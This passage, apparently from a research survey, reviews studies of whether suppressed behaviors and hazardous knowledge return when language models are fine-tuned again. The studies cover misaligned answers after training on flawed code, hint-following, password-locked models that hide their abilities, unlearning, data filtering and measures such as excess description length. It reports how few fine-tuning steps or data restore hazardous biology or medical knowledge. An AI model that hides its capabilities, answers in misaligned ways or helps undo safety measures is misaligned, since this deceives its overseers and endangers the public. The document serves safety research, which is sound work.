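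GPT-4o-mini both rewarded the model during PEARL training and graded its final answers, so the model might have learned to write answers that this particular judge rates well. That is unlikely, because three other judges gave the PEARL model misalignment rates of at most 1.38% at every checkpoint. The choice of model being trained matters more. On Qwen3-8B, misalignment under GRPO and a variant of SFT stayed at or below about 2% even after 30,000 examples, so PEARL had little room to improve on them.

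Further training on 6,000 math and coding reasoning examples raised the SFT model's hint-following rate to 11.1%. On GPT-OSS-20B, the same examples raised the rate from 6.6% to 12.4% after GRPO and from 2.0% to 4.1% after PEARL. All three rates roughly doubled, so PEARL's lower final rate mostly reflects its lower starting point. The rates are based on only the 115 or so test questions, out of 200, that the model answered correctly without a cue, so a rise from 2.0% to 4.1% is only two or three more questions.

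The same treatment reduced the SFT model's rate of harmful answers from 3.62% to 0.88%. On Qwen3-4B, GRPO without initial SFT had failed to suppress hint-following, leaving it at 74.8%, but training on the reasoning problems brought it down to 5.2%. Ordinary training can evidently weaken an unwanted tendency as well as restore it.

### Data that looks harmless

The original bad data and unrelated reasoning problems are very different, but much subtler differences in the data can also determine whether suppressed material returns. Yoon and colleagues showed this with a Llama-2 7B chat model that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. They used several unlearning methods to make the model forget ten of the authors. They tested whether it could still give those authors' full names when asked, for example, who was born in Kuwait City on a certain date.

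They tried to restore the names by training on two datasets, neither of which contained the test questions. One asked other things about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born, and included their names. The other asked for full names in the same wording as the test, but about authors the model was never meant to forget. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the unwanted text less well, the data about the forgotten authors restored none of the names, even with many relearning steps. The questions about other authors restored them within a few steps.

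To explain this, the researchers measured the probability that the unlearned model assigned to each part of the correct answer. Unlearning had suppressed the stock phrase "The full name of the author is" much more than the name that followed it. Training on other authors' names made the phrase likely again, and the model then produced the forgotten names too. The two datasets also changed the weights in different directions, and the update from the similarly worded questions was much closer to the one that the forgotten questions themselves would have produced.

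Based on this explanation, the researchers tested a fix. Before unlearning, they had GPT-4o reword the questions about the authors to be forgotten in many ways, so that the model could not succeed by suppressing one phrase. After 50 steps of unlearning on the varied questions, training on the similarly worded data no longer restored the names. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, because it needed fewer steps to forget.

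The experiment gives strong evidence that wording can matter more than topic, but its setting was unusually favorable to that result. The facts came from fine-tuning and the questions followed rigid templates, unlike most of what a model learns in pretraining. For testers, this means that a filter that removes all training data about a forbidden subject may still let through data that restores it. The training method also matters. Yoon and colleagues found that LoRA restored the names faster than training all the weights did.

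### Password-locked models

An influential early test measured how many demonstrations it takes to bring out an ability that a model certainly has. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then fine-tuned the models on correct answers without the password, and compared the resulting performance with the models' performance when given the password. They tested models with about 7 billion parameters on four tasks: writing code, solving math problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

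On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU, which has one-letter answers, took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a single letter carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorize. Performance at explaining mistakes in code recovered quickly but stayed below the level the password unlocked, probably because the model could not imitate the reference explanations well. When the demonstrations came from the strong model that the locked one had learned to imitate, performance on every task almost reached the level the password unlocked.

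"A single demonstration" here means one distinct example, not one training step. The researchers trained on the same few examples many times because this worked best. The training therefore took more steps and compute than readers might expect from the phrase, though the amount was still small.

Unlocking also spread beyond the demonstrations. Training on one category of math problems unlocked the others, and in several cases training on one subject unlocked another that had its own password. However, poor demonstrations limited the recovery. Fine-tuning on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised performance above Llama 7B's own but often left it far below the hidden level, no matter how many answers the researchers used. A tester who lacks good examples can therefore mistake a hidden ability for a missing one. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to check answers, and it often worked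 instead. It failed on math when the locked model's visible performance was so poor that it almost never found a correct answer to reward.

These results concern capabilities that the researchers deliberately hid with a simple password rule. Half of the locking data also gave the model practice at the hidden skill, which may have kept it unusually easy to recover. In a toy task with 18-million-parameter models, those locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards by fine-tuning. This is some evidence that behavior formed during the main training run is harder to change than behavior added later, though even the models locked from the start needed few demonstrations.

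### Summarizing the whole curve

A threshold crossing reduces each relearning curve to one point. Dahlgren and Muhamed propose a measure that uses the entire curve, the tamper resistance integral:

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ S(t) × C(t) dt

where t is the number of training steps, T the length of the run, S(t) a safety score and C(t) a capability score. In their tests, S is the share of questions about hazardous biology that the model gets wrong, and C is its average accuracy on three general tests. They trained each model for 500 steps on each of four kinds of data and measured both scores every 100 steps. The published results lie between 0 and 1, so they are evidently averages over the run, meaning the integral divided by T.

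Dahlgren and Muhamed point out that a model that stays safe for 400 steps is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. Comparing only the start and end of training would miss this difference, while the integral is higher for the model that lasted longer. The integral also doesn't require an arbitrary threshold. Multiplying the safety and usefulness scores at each step, before averaging, means that a step raises the result only if the model is both safe and useful at that point.

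That last feature made a large difference for TAR, whose developers had reported that it withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning. The TAR model averaged 0.917 on safety but only 0.144 on capability, and it came last of the 11 models tested, with a TRI of 0.145. The safety score corresponds to 8.3% accuracy on questions with four options. Random guessing would give 25%, so the model was probably failing to produce readable answers rather than lacking the knowledge.

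However, the integral can give the same score to models that behave very differently. Suppose two models both have a constant capability of 0.6. One has a safety score of 0.7 for the first 250 steps and 0.3 for the remaining 250, while the other has a safety score of 0.5 throughout. Capability times safety averages 0.30 for both. A safety threshold of 0.6 would separate them, because the first model falls below it at step 250 and the second starts below it.

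Phi-3-Mini, which has no special defense, ranked first among the real models with a score of 0.358. A model that never knew much hazardous biology, or that is slow to learn it, can score well even if nothing was suppressed. The score therefore measures how safe and capable a model was during training, which is not quite the same as how hard it was to restore what had been suppressed.

Small differences in the integral also mean little. Llama 3 8B defended with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during safety training, scored 0.321, while undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. This gap of 0.005 is smaller than the 0.022 change from altering the batch size, and the two models started from different weights. Each test also used only 100 questions, which adds noise. Publishing the curve itself, with one or two threshold crossings, would avoid most of these problems.

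### Why behavior can return so quickly

One explanation is that pretraining uses vastly more data than the training that follows it, so the later changes are easy to undo. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency to return to pretrained behavior "elasticity". They treat a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts text well can also compress it well. They argue that a model with limited capacity gains most by fitting its largest dataset, so training on new data weakens its fit to the smaller datasets first.

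Let D₁ be the large pretraining dataset, D₂ the small safety dataset and D₃ an even smaller set of new data. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses the first two, and let l be the size of D₃ divided by the size of D₂. Under certain assumptions about the data, Ji and colleagues derive

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl), where k = |D₁| / |D₂|

The symbol Θ means that the two sides grow in proportion, up to constant factors. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times larger than the safety data, a little new training damages the fit to the safety data on the order of 10,000 times faster than it changes the fit to the pretraining data. The researchers compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The stiffer spring, which stands for the larger dataset, stretches less when the pair is pulled.

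To test the idea, they fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative or unsafe ones. Models trained on more positive or safe examples started with better scores but lost them faster and ended up worse. Scores fell steeply at first and then leveled off, which is consistent with a model reverting toward its pretrained state. They also fell more steeply in larger models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining, from 2 to 3 trillion tokens.

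The theorem is weaker evidence than the experiments. It describes a model trained on all three datasets together, whereas real safety training comes after pretraining, and the order matters. A few thousand examples of flawed code can change a model pretrained on trillions of tokens, which would hardly be possible if only the amount of data counted. The theorem also depends on an assumption about how the data is distributed, which Ji and colleagues name as their main theoretical limitation.

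A different explanation is that fine-tuning changes what a model outputs long before it changes the internal features that support the behavior. Luo, Lee and colleagues studied this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (2026), using an artificial language whose structure they knew completely. Each "sentence" of 16 symbols is generated from a tree with four levels, and a symbol at any level can expand in six ways. They trained a network of 12.6 million parameters on this language, then fine-tuned it on sentences that used only three of the six expansions. The omitted expansions are like a suppressed behavior, because the network has learned them but is no longer trained to produce them.

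Soon the network almost never produced the deleted expansions. To test whether it still represented their meaning, the researchers replaced an allowed expansion in a sentence with a deleted one that meant the same thing, and compared the network's activations. The activations stayed nearly identical, and the network could still use the deleted expansions to predict what came next. This changed only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning.

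The two changes seem to have different causes. Suppressing an output takes many small updates in the same direction, so after t steps at learning rate η, the weights have moved a distance proportional to ηt. Random updates partly cancel out, so they move the weights only by about η√t. Solving each expression for the time needed to cover a fixed distance gives

t ∝ 1/η for consistent updates, and t ∝ 1/η² for random ones.

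Tripling the learning rate should therefore make suppression three times as fast and the loss of internal features nine times as fast. The researchers tried three learning rates, and the curves matched both predictions. They also tested what happened when training stopped pushing down outputs that were already very unlikely. The internal features decayed as quickly as before, so continued pressure on the outputs did not cause the decay.

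Luo and colleagues then ran a relearning test. They took copies of the network saved at different points of the fine-tuning, retrained each on the full language, and counted the steps until deleted expansions made up 45% of its output, compared with 50% in the original language. While the internal features were intact, the upper three levels of the tree returned much faster than a network with random weights could learn them. That advantage mostly disappeared once the features had decayed. But relearning began to take longer before the features showed any sign of decay, because fine-tuning kept making the deleted expansions less likely and undoing that took extra steps. A longer relearning time therefore doesn't prove that a model has lost the underlying ability. The test used only one random seed.

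The same pattern appeared in a 34-million-parameter model that had learned English and French and was then trained on English alone. It had almost stopped writing French long before step 100 of the English-only training, but its internal handling of French sentences deteriorated only after about step 100. The model recovered French immediately if the researchers reintroduced it before that point, and relearned it much more slowly if they waited longer. They also tested code formatting habits in larger models, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and found a similar gap between output and internal handling only in limited cases.

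The two explanations lead to different predictions about longer suppression training. Ji and colleagues found that more safety training led to a faster fall afterwards, while Luo and colleagues found that longer fine-tuning made the deleted expansions slower to return at every level. The results may be compatible, because Ji's team measured how steeply a score fell after at most 10,000 examples, and Luo's team counted steps to a fixed threshold after up to 10 million steps. But they have opposite implications for whether a developer should keep training after the unwanted behavior has disappeared.

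Neither study tested tendencies like hint-following, and the PEARL results suggest that the amount of data and the length of training don't fully explain how long suppression lasts. He and colleagues trained models with SFT, GRPO and PEARL on the same 500 safety prompts, with the same number of weight updates. After further training on 18,000 examples of flawed code, misaligned answers returned to 14.82% with SFT, 6.28% with GRPO and 1.67% with PEARL. Much of the difference must therefore come from what the model practiced during the safety updates.

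## How does that compare with a model that never learned the behavior?

Suppose 100 steps of fine-tuning bring a suppressed behavior back. If a similar model that never learned the behavior takes 10,000 steps to acquire it, the suppressed model must have kept much of what produces it. If the other model takes 90 steps, the suppressed model had no head start. The step count alone can't distinguish these cases, so the same test has to be run on a comparison model, called a reference model.

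### Choosing the reference

The most direct comparison is with a model retrained from scratch on the same data without the unwanted material. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) uses "untraining" for the goal of matching a model trained without particular examples, and reserves "unlearning" for matching a model trained without any examples of the behavior. For instance, a model trained without ten particular articles about a virus may still answer questions about it because other articles contain the same facts, while a model trained without any text about the virus would not have learned those facts.

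Let D be the full training data, S the examples a developer gives the suppression method, and S_full all the examples of the behavior in D. The target of untraining is a model trained on D∖S (D without S), and the target of unlearning is a model trained on D∖S_full. Only a comparison with a model trained on D∖S_full can show whether a behavior is gone, because a model trained on D∖S may itself show the behavior. A suppressed model could then match it perfectly without having lost any of the behavior. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that specifying S_full may be impossible in practice.

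Developers can approximate D∖S_full by running a filter over the pretraining data, but filters make mistakes. The filter in *DETER*, which looked for medical documents, caught 99% of them in a test, but only 45% of the documents it removed were medical. Medical documents that the filter misses teach the reference model some medicine, which makes a suppressed model look better by comparison. Removing harmless documents can have the opposite effect, because the reference model then lacks related knowledge that would help it learn. Artificial tasks avoid this problem because researchers know exactly which data to leave out. For example, when Lee and colleagues compared a bilingual model with one trained only on English, they knew which half of the data was Korean.

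Another possible reference is a model in which nobody has suppressed the behavior. *DETER* uses such a model's score on the unwanted behavior as the threshold for calling the behavior restored. Giving this model the same harmful training as a defended model also shows whether the defense delays anything. Zloczower and colleagues made this comparison and found that most of the defenses they tested did not. But an unsuppressed model already has the behavior, so if a defended model holds out longer, that is not evidence that the behavior was removed.

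### The cost ratio

Using the restoration cost C(M) defined earlier, the comparison with a model that never learned the behavior is

R = C(M) / C(M₀)

where M is the suppressed model and M₀ the reference. Both costs must use the same class of interventions, the same threshold and the same floor on usefulness.

If R is well below 1, something the model learned earlier remains and speeds up the behavior's return. In the example with 100 and 10,000 steps, R is 0.01. A value near 1 meets Google DeepMind's standard for removal. A value above 1 means the behavior is harder to teach to the suppressed model than to one that never had it.

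*Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes the Anamnesis Index, which compares how many passes through the forgotten data an unlearned model and a model retrained without that data need to reach the original model's accuracy. Because the last fraction of a percent can take arbitrarily long, the count stops once accuracy is within a chosen margin of the original. The survey interprets an index near 1 as effective unlearning and one far below 1 as a sign that information remains.

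The ratio R is less certain than either count. Each count is an upper bound from the best attack the testers found, and the ratio of two upper bounds is not itself a bound. A badly tuned attack on the suppressed model raises R, and a badly tuned attack on the reference model lowers it. A fair test therefore tunes the attack separately for each model.

A ratio near 1 can also result when leftover knowledge speeds up relearning but changes to the weights slow down all learning enough to cancel this out. The BERT-Tiny experiment sped up relearning just by rescaling some weights, and a developer could rescale them in the other direction to raise R without removing any knowledge.

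### What filtering the data achieves

If removal means matching a model that never learned the material, it matters how well such a model resists tampering. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used ordinary data for some models and removed most of the text on hazardous biology for others.

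To build the filter, they had another language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on the subject, which produced a blocklist of 6,178 terms. They treated any document containing at least two of these terms as suspect. The stricter filter discarded every suspect document, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9% in a shorter final stage. A milder version sent the suspect documents in the final stage to a small classifier, which rejected only about half of them. In tests on labeled documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but roughly half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

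The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions with four options. Always picking the longest option scores 46% on it, so they dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the strictly filtered one 35.4%. In another version, where the models had to rate each answer without seeing the other options, they scored 36.3% and 24.4%; guessing would give 25%. Strict filtering lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than two points.

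They then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 papers about hazardous biology, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, more than ten times as much as models protected by existing post-training methods. The main method they compared was circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful text no longer produces its usual activations. The cost ratio for post-training suppression of hazardous knowledge is therefore below 0.1.

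Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology separated the two approaches even more clearly. It quickly wore away the protection from circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Unrelated text can reactivate knowledge that a model still holds, but it can't supply knowledge that was never there. (Image classifiers have shown a similar effect, recovering forgotten classes after training on only the retained ones, as a later section describes.)

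O'Brien and colleagues ask whether 10,000 steps is enough, and note that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. Their attack took about 34 GPU hours (17 hours on two GPUs), while training each model took about 15,600. They think an attacker is more likely to be limited by a lack of good data than by compute, since the WMDP questions and papers reportedly cost over $200,000 to produce.

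Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The researchers generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. A model with web search may therefore give hazardous answers without further training, even if its weights contain none of the relevant facts. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, so the two defenses complement each other. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models and also gave them the abstract, every defense failed, including the combinations.

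### Training a fresh student

Filtering has to happen before pretraining and requires sorting the entire dataset. Lee and colleagues sought similar resistance from a finished model. They used distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's output probabilities. In their English and Korean experiment, a student that started from random weights learned Korean about as slowly as its English-only teacher, which suggested that students should start that way.

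In practice no perfect teacher is available, so the researchers instead used a model whose unwanted behavior they had suppressed with ordinary unlearning methods. They distilled this teacher into a fresh student, then retrained both on the suppressed material, which was Korean in one experiment and multiplication and division in the other. The students relearned the material much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

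This is probably because the student learns only from the teacher's outputs. A suppressed teacher's weights may still support Korean, but if those weights no longer affect its outputs, the student isn't trained to develop the same ability. So any ability that still shows in the outputs can pass to the student. In the arithmetic experiment, the unlearning method RMU left the teacher with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, compared with 1.3% for a method that makes the model's answers as uncertain as possible. The RMU teacher's student was also less resistant to relearning.

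Training a student from scratch costs about as much as pretraining. The partial version, called UNDO, damages the suppressed model instead of discarding it, and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α) × θ_suppressed + α × β × N

where N is random noise of the kind used to initialize a new network, β scales the noise, and α runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (none of the old weights survive). The researchers then train the damaged model to match the suppressed one's outputs until it regains 95% of its performance on the abilities they want to keep, or until it has seen the whole pretraining dataset once.

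To measure how far this closes the gap, they use two references at once:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_suppressed) / (P_filtered − P_suppressed)

Each P is performance on the unwanted task after relearning. Suppose the suppressed model scores 80% after the same attack, the filtered model 20% and the UNDO model 35%. The robustness is (35 − 80) / (20 − 80), or 0.75, so UNDO has closed three quarters of the gap between the suppressed and filtered models. This formula compares performance after a fixed amount of training, whereas the cost ratio compares the training needed to reach a fixed performance.

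For Korean, robustness and compute rose roughly in proportion as α increased. For arithmetic, UNDO did little until α reached about 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the compute and needing labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. A developer who already plans to distill a model, for example to make it cheaper to run, could get much of this benefit with little extra compute by suppressing the unwanted ability first.

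The results were weaker on a more realistic test. The researchers used UNDO to suppress hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity in Gemma-2-2B, a model pretrained by Google. Relearning became slower, but the model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they did not train long enough to repair the damage, because they distilled on only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining used. Nobody has yet shown that UNDO can match filtering's resistance to relearning in a model that learned its hazardous knowledge from ordinary web text.

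### Suppression during pretraining

Distillation and UNDO are meant to bring R up to 1, while *DETER* tried to raise it above 1. The experiments used general medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, in four models with between 113 million and 1.03 billion parameters. The researchers removed the most strongly medical documents from the pretraining data, up to 20% of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they also took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, which added about 2% to the computation.

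They then fine-tuned each model on articles from PubMed, a biomedical database, until it predicted new PubMed text as well as a model pretrained on unfiltered data. For each model, they searched for the learning rate that reached that level fastest. The table shows the number of tokens this took, in millions, averaged over three runs. They applied RMU to the filtered model after pretraining. RMU here pushes the model's activations on medical text toward a random direction.

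| Parameters | Filtering only | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression | Suppression ÷ filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.05 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.07 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.53 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.36 |

The last column gives the cost ratio relative to the filtered model. For RMU the ratio is about 1.5 at the largest size, but most of the medical text had already been filtered out of the RMU models' pretraining data. The experiment therefore shows only what RMU adds to filtering, not whether unlearning the material after pretraining can work better than never learning it.

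The ratio of 20 shows that suppression during pretraining is a much better method than filtering alone, but by this measure an attacker with a little PubMed text could still undo it almost immediately. The 2.09 million fine-tuning tokens needed are about 0.01% of the roughly 20.6 billion tokens the largest model saw in pretraining. At 40,960 tokens per step, fine-tuning overcame the protection in about 51 steps for the suppressed model, fewer than four for the RMU model and two or three for the filtered model. Because the filtered model's count is so small, one step more or less would change the ratio considerably.

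That measure is narrow, however, because predicting PubMed text well depends on its style and vocabulary as well as on medical facts. When the filtered model with 521 million parameters caught up on PubMed text, it was still no better at medical questions than before the fine-tuning. The suppressed model had improved on the questions but was still worse than the filtered one. A threshold based on medical questions would therefore have required more fine-tuning for both models, and perhaps given a different ratio. This may also help explain why filtering withstood 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*, which tested answers to questions, but only two or three here. The studies also differed in model size, subject and training settings.

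How hard it is for a filtered model to learn what was removed depends on the data available. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents. At 1.8 billion parameters, this made learning medicine 7,000 times less efficient in pretraining compute. Yet when *DETER* applied the same kind of filter to its largest model, the model caught up after training on 0.23 million tokens of PubMed text. The factor of 7,000 applies when a model keeps training on filtered data, whereas an attacker supplies the medical content directly.

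A suppressed model can resist fine-tuning more than a model that never saw medical text, because gradient ascent pushes the suppressed model's predictions away from that text. Before fine-tuning, the largest filtered model's error on PubMed text was 0.21 above the unfiltered model's, and the suppressed model's was 8.04 above. But a large initial error is not enough, since RMU raised it by 4.05 and barely slowed the attack. In a side experiment at 113 million parameters, sharing the optimizer's running averages of past updates between pretraining and suppression raised the initial error from 0.47 to 10.99 above the unfiltered model's. The cost ratio stayed at about 1.6, and nearly all the extra error vanished within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

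The researchers do not know why suppression during pretraining lasts longer. It might leave less medical knowledge in the model, or it might arrange the same knowledge so that fine-tuning takes longer to reach it. A ratio of 20 fits both explanations. The evidence comes from one pretraining run per model, and the largest model is small by current standards, so the rise in the ratio with size may not continue.

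### References for tendencies

All these references concern knowledge or skills, which come from an identifiable part of the training data. For example, a filter can find most documents about virology. Tendencies are harder to trace because examples of people deferring to authority, telling convenient lies or cutting corners occur throughout ordinary text. S_full therefore has no clear boundary for a tendency.

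In the hint-following experiment by He and colleagues, neither original model can serve as a model that never learned the behavior, because GPT-OSS-20B already followed hints 26.1% of the time and Qwen3-4B 19.8%. If the threshold for restoration is 5%, the original GPT-OSS-20B is already past it, so the effort needed to reach it is zero and the ratio is undefined. Most of the suppression methods pushed the rate far below the original, so "restored" could mean a return to the original rate or to the much higher rate that the researchers trained into the model.

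The original model is a better reference for the tendency to give harmful answers after training on flawed code, because it rarely gave such answers. If its rate of harmful answers rose linearly during training on flawed code, it passed 5% after about 600 examples. Dividing the earlier estimates for the repaired models by 600 gives ratios of about 1.2 for plain fine-tuning, about 7 for GRPO and more than 30 for PEARL.

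By the DeepMind standard, even plain fine-tuning would count as removal here, although the fine-tuned model started with more misaligned answers than the original. Because the reference model is so easy to corrupt, a ratio near 1 means that a repaired model is about as easy to corrupt as it was before the researchers introduced the fault. This is useful to know, but much weaker than showing that the tendency is absent.

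A model pretrained on filtered data works less well as a reference for tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another team, one of them pretrained without toxic and harmful text. Both had then learned to refuse harmful requests. The filtered model's refusals were only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the other model's, and were much easier to undo by putting examples of compliance in the prompt. The researchers suggest that filtering protects against behavior that requires precise facts, but not behavior that requires only a certain style of response. This is still a hypothesis based on small models, but it fits the flawed-code results.

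Some have proposed a different explanation, that models must see bad behavior in training to learn to refuse it. Rathi and Radford's results count against this as a general rule, since their models learned to refuse medical questions better with filtering than without. A model may not need to understand a recognizable topic well to refuse it, but it might need more understanding to refuse harmful requests of every kind.

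If testers don't have a model that never had the tendency, they can compare the effort needed to restore the tendency with the effort needed to teach the same model an unrelated behavior. The next section describes such controls.

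## How little information, or how few parameters, can restore the behavior?

If a model has learned the answers to a set of questions but doesn't give them, training only has to change that general tendency, which may take very little information. If the model never learned the answers, training has to supply the facts, which take up space in the weights. How much information training must add to produce a behavior is therefore evidence of whether the model already had it.

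Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* to distinguish two kinds of fine-tuning. Eliciting brings out a capability that the model already has, and teaching gives it one that it lacks. Accuracy alone doesn't tell them apart, because both can start from the same test score and end at the same higher score. The researchers therefore measure excess description length (EDL), the number of bits of useful information that a model takes from its training data.

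### Excess description length

If a model assigns probability p to an answer, a code based on the model's predictions can represent that answer in −log₂ p bits. An answer with probability 1/4 takes 2 bits, and one the model is nearly sure of takes almost none. Training a language model minimizes this code length, usually called cross-entropy loss, so ordinary training logs already record it.

Now suppose that Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and have agreed on exactly how to train it. Alice has n questions with their answers, and Bob has only the questions. Alice uses the model to encode the first answer and sends it to Bob, who uses his copy to decode it. Both then train on that answer, which keeps their copies identical, and move on to the next. As the model improves, the answers take fewer bits to send. The total is

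MDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ)

where θᵢ₋₁ stands for the weights after i − 1 examples, and ℓ is the cost of encoding answer yᵢ to question xᵢ with those weights. MDL stands for minimum description length. Each answer counts only once, before the model has trained on it, so memorizing answers doesn't lower the total.

Not all of these bits improve the model. Even after training, it can't predict new answers perfectly, and each one still costs an average of L_test(θ*) bits, where θ* stands for the final weights. Subtracting that remaining cost for n answers leaves the information that the model absorbed:

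EDL = MDL − n × L_test(θ*)

Suppose two models start at chance on four-option questions, so the first answer takes 2 bits to encode for each model. Both train on 100 questions and finish equally accurate, at 0.1 bits per new answer. For the model that already contained the knowledge, the second answer takes 0.5 bits and each later one takes 0.1. For the model that had to learn the subject, the number of bits per answer falls linearly from 2 to 0.1 over the 100 questions.

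| | Already knew the subject | Had to learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Bits to send 100 answers (MDL) | 12.3 | 105 |
| Bits the final model needs for 100 answers | 10 | 10 |
| EDL | 2.3 | 95 |

The second model absorbed about 40 times as much information to reach the same accuracy. Another 100 questions would add about 10 bits to each of the top two rows and leave the EDL unchanged, because the models would learn nothing new from them.

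A few bits can be enough to transform a model's performance if they select one of several responses the model has already learned. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to eight rules, and only one of them predicts the answer in the first example. The model gives that answer a probability of 1/8, so seeing it provides 3 bits of information, which is enough to identify the rule to apply to every later question.

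Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is never negative on average, as long as no training update is expected to make the model worse on new data. Very high learning rates and overfitting can violate this condition. If the answers are random, the expected EDL is zero however long training lasts, because nothing the model memorizes helps with new questions. In general, the expected EDL equals n times the gap between the model's average loss during the first pass through the data and its final loss. With enough data, and training that finds nearly the best possible weights, EDL per example converges to surplus description length per example. This older measure subtracts the lowest loss that any weights could achieve, which testers rarely know.

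EDL also depends on the training procedure. A lower learning rate can raise it simply because the model spends longer making bad predictions, so comparisons between models should use the same training settings.

Suppression can also inflate the EDL. Safety training can lower the probability of an answer to one in a million, and the first such answer then takes about 20 bits to encode instead of 2. Those 20 bits count toward the EDL even if a single example fully restores the behavior and the model learns nothing about the subject. Donoway and colleagues describe a similar problem with format, since a model absorbs a burst of information when it learns to begin its replies with a phrase like "The answer is". They recommend scoring only the words that carry the answer. This also suits unlearned models, because Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning had suppressed a stock opening phrase much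 more than the names that followed it.

### Signatures of eliciting and teaching

EDL per example should change with the amount of data in different ways depending on whether training elicits or teaches. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with a task made up of K separate concepts. Each example covers one concept at random, and the model learns a concept from a single example, which saves Δ bits on every later question about it. If K is large, then after n examples,

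EDL ≈ KΔ × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)]

With 100 concepts worth 1 bit each, this gives:

| Examples | EDL in bits | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 179 | 53 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 |

The first examples contribute little because most test questions involve concepts that the training examples haven't covered yet. EDL per example rises until there are about 1.8 examples per concept, then falls as new examples begin to repeat what the model has already learned. If the model already has the concepts and training only has to get it to use them, total EDL barely grows after the first few examples, so EDL per example falls from the start.

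Donoway and colleagues report these two patterns in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. When they first taught a model a skill such as multiplication, a later task changed from teaching to eliciting and needed 10 to 100 times less information. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they controlled whether the model already had the skill. *Bits That Count* (2026) found across several model families that eliciting takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, sometimes only a few bits from one example. The tasks included reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following.

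These are ordinary capabilities that nobody had tried to suppress, and most have many parts. A tendency can be much simpler. A model that has never ended its answers with a joke might pick up the habit from one or two examples, and its EDL per example would fall from the start, just as it does when training elicits a capability the model already has. Such a habit is like a task with only one concept, where the first example teaches everything, even if the concept is new. A low EDL therefore indicates that the model had little left to learn, which could be because it already had the behavior or because the behavior is simple.

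### Counting parameters

A rougher way to limit information is to restrict how many parameters training may change. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of a performance gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. The gap is the difference between the pretrained model's score and its score after full fine-tuning. If s(k) is the score after training k parameters and N is the total number,

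gap recovered = [s(k) − s(0)] / [s(N) − s(0)]

Plotted against the number of trained parameters, recovery followed an S-shaped logistic curve, across different tasks, model sizes and model families.

Even at 32 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text. That is far too little to contain a general skill such as reasoning, so nearly all of the skill must come from the weights that training did not change. The parameter counts are upper bounds on how many are needed, since fewer might be enough if they were chosen better.

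The number of parameters needed to restore a behavior also depends on how the tester trains the model. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) introduced TinyLoRA, a method whose updates often take up less than a kilobyte. These updates came close to the performance of full fine-tuning, but only with reinforcement learning on large models. A tester who used supervised fine-tuning could therefore conclude that a capability needs many parameters when reinforcement learning would need a handful.

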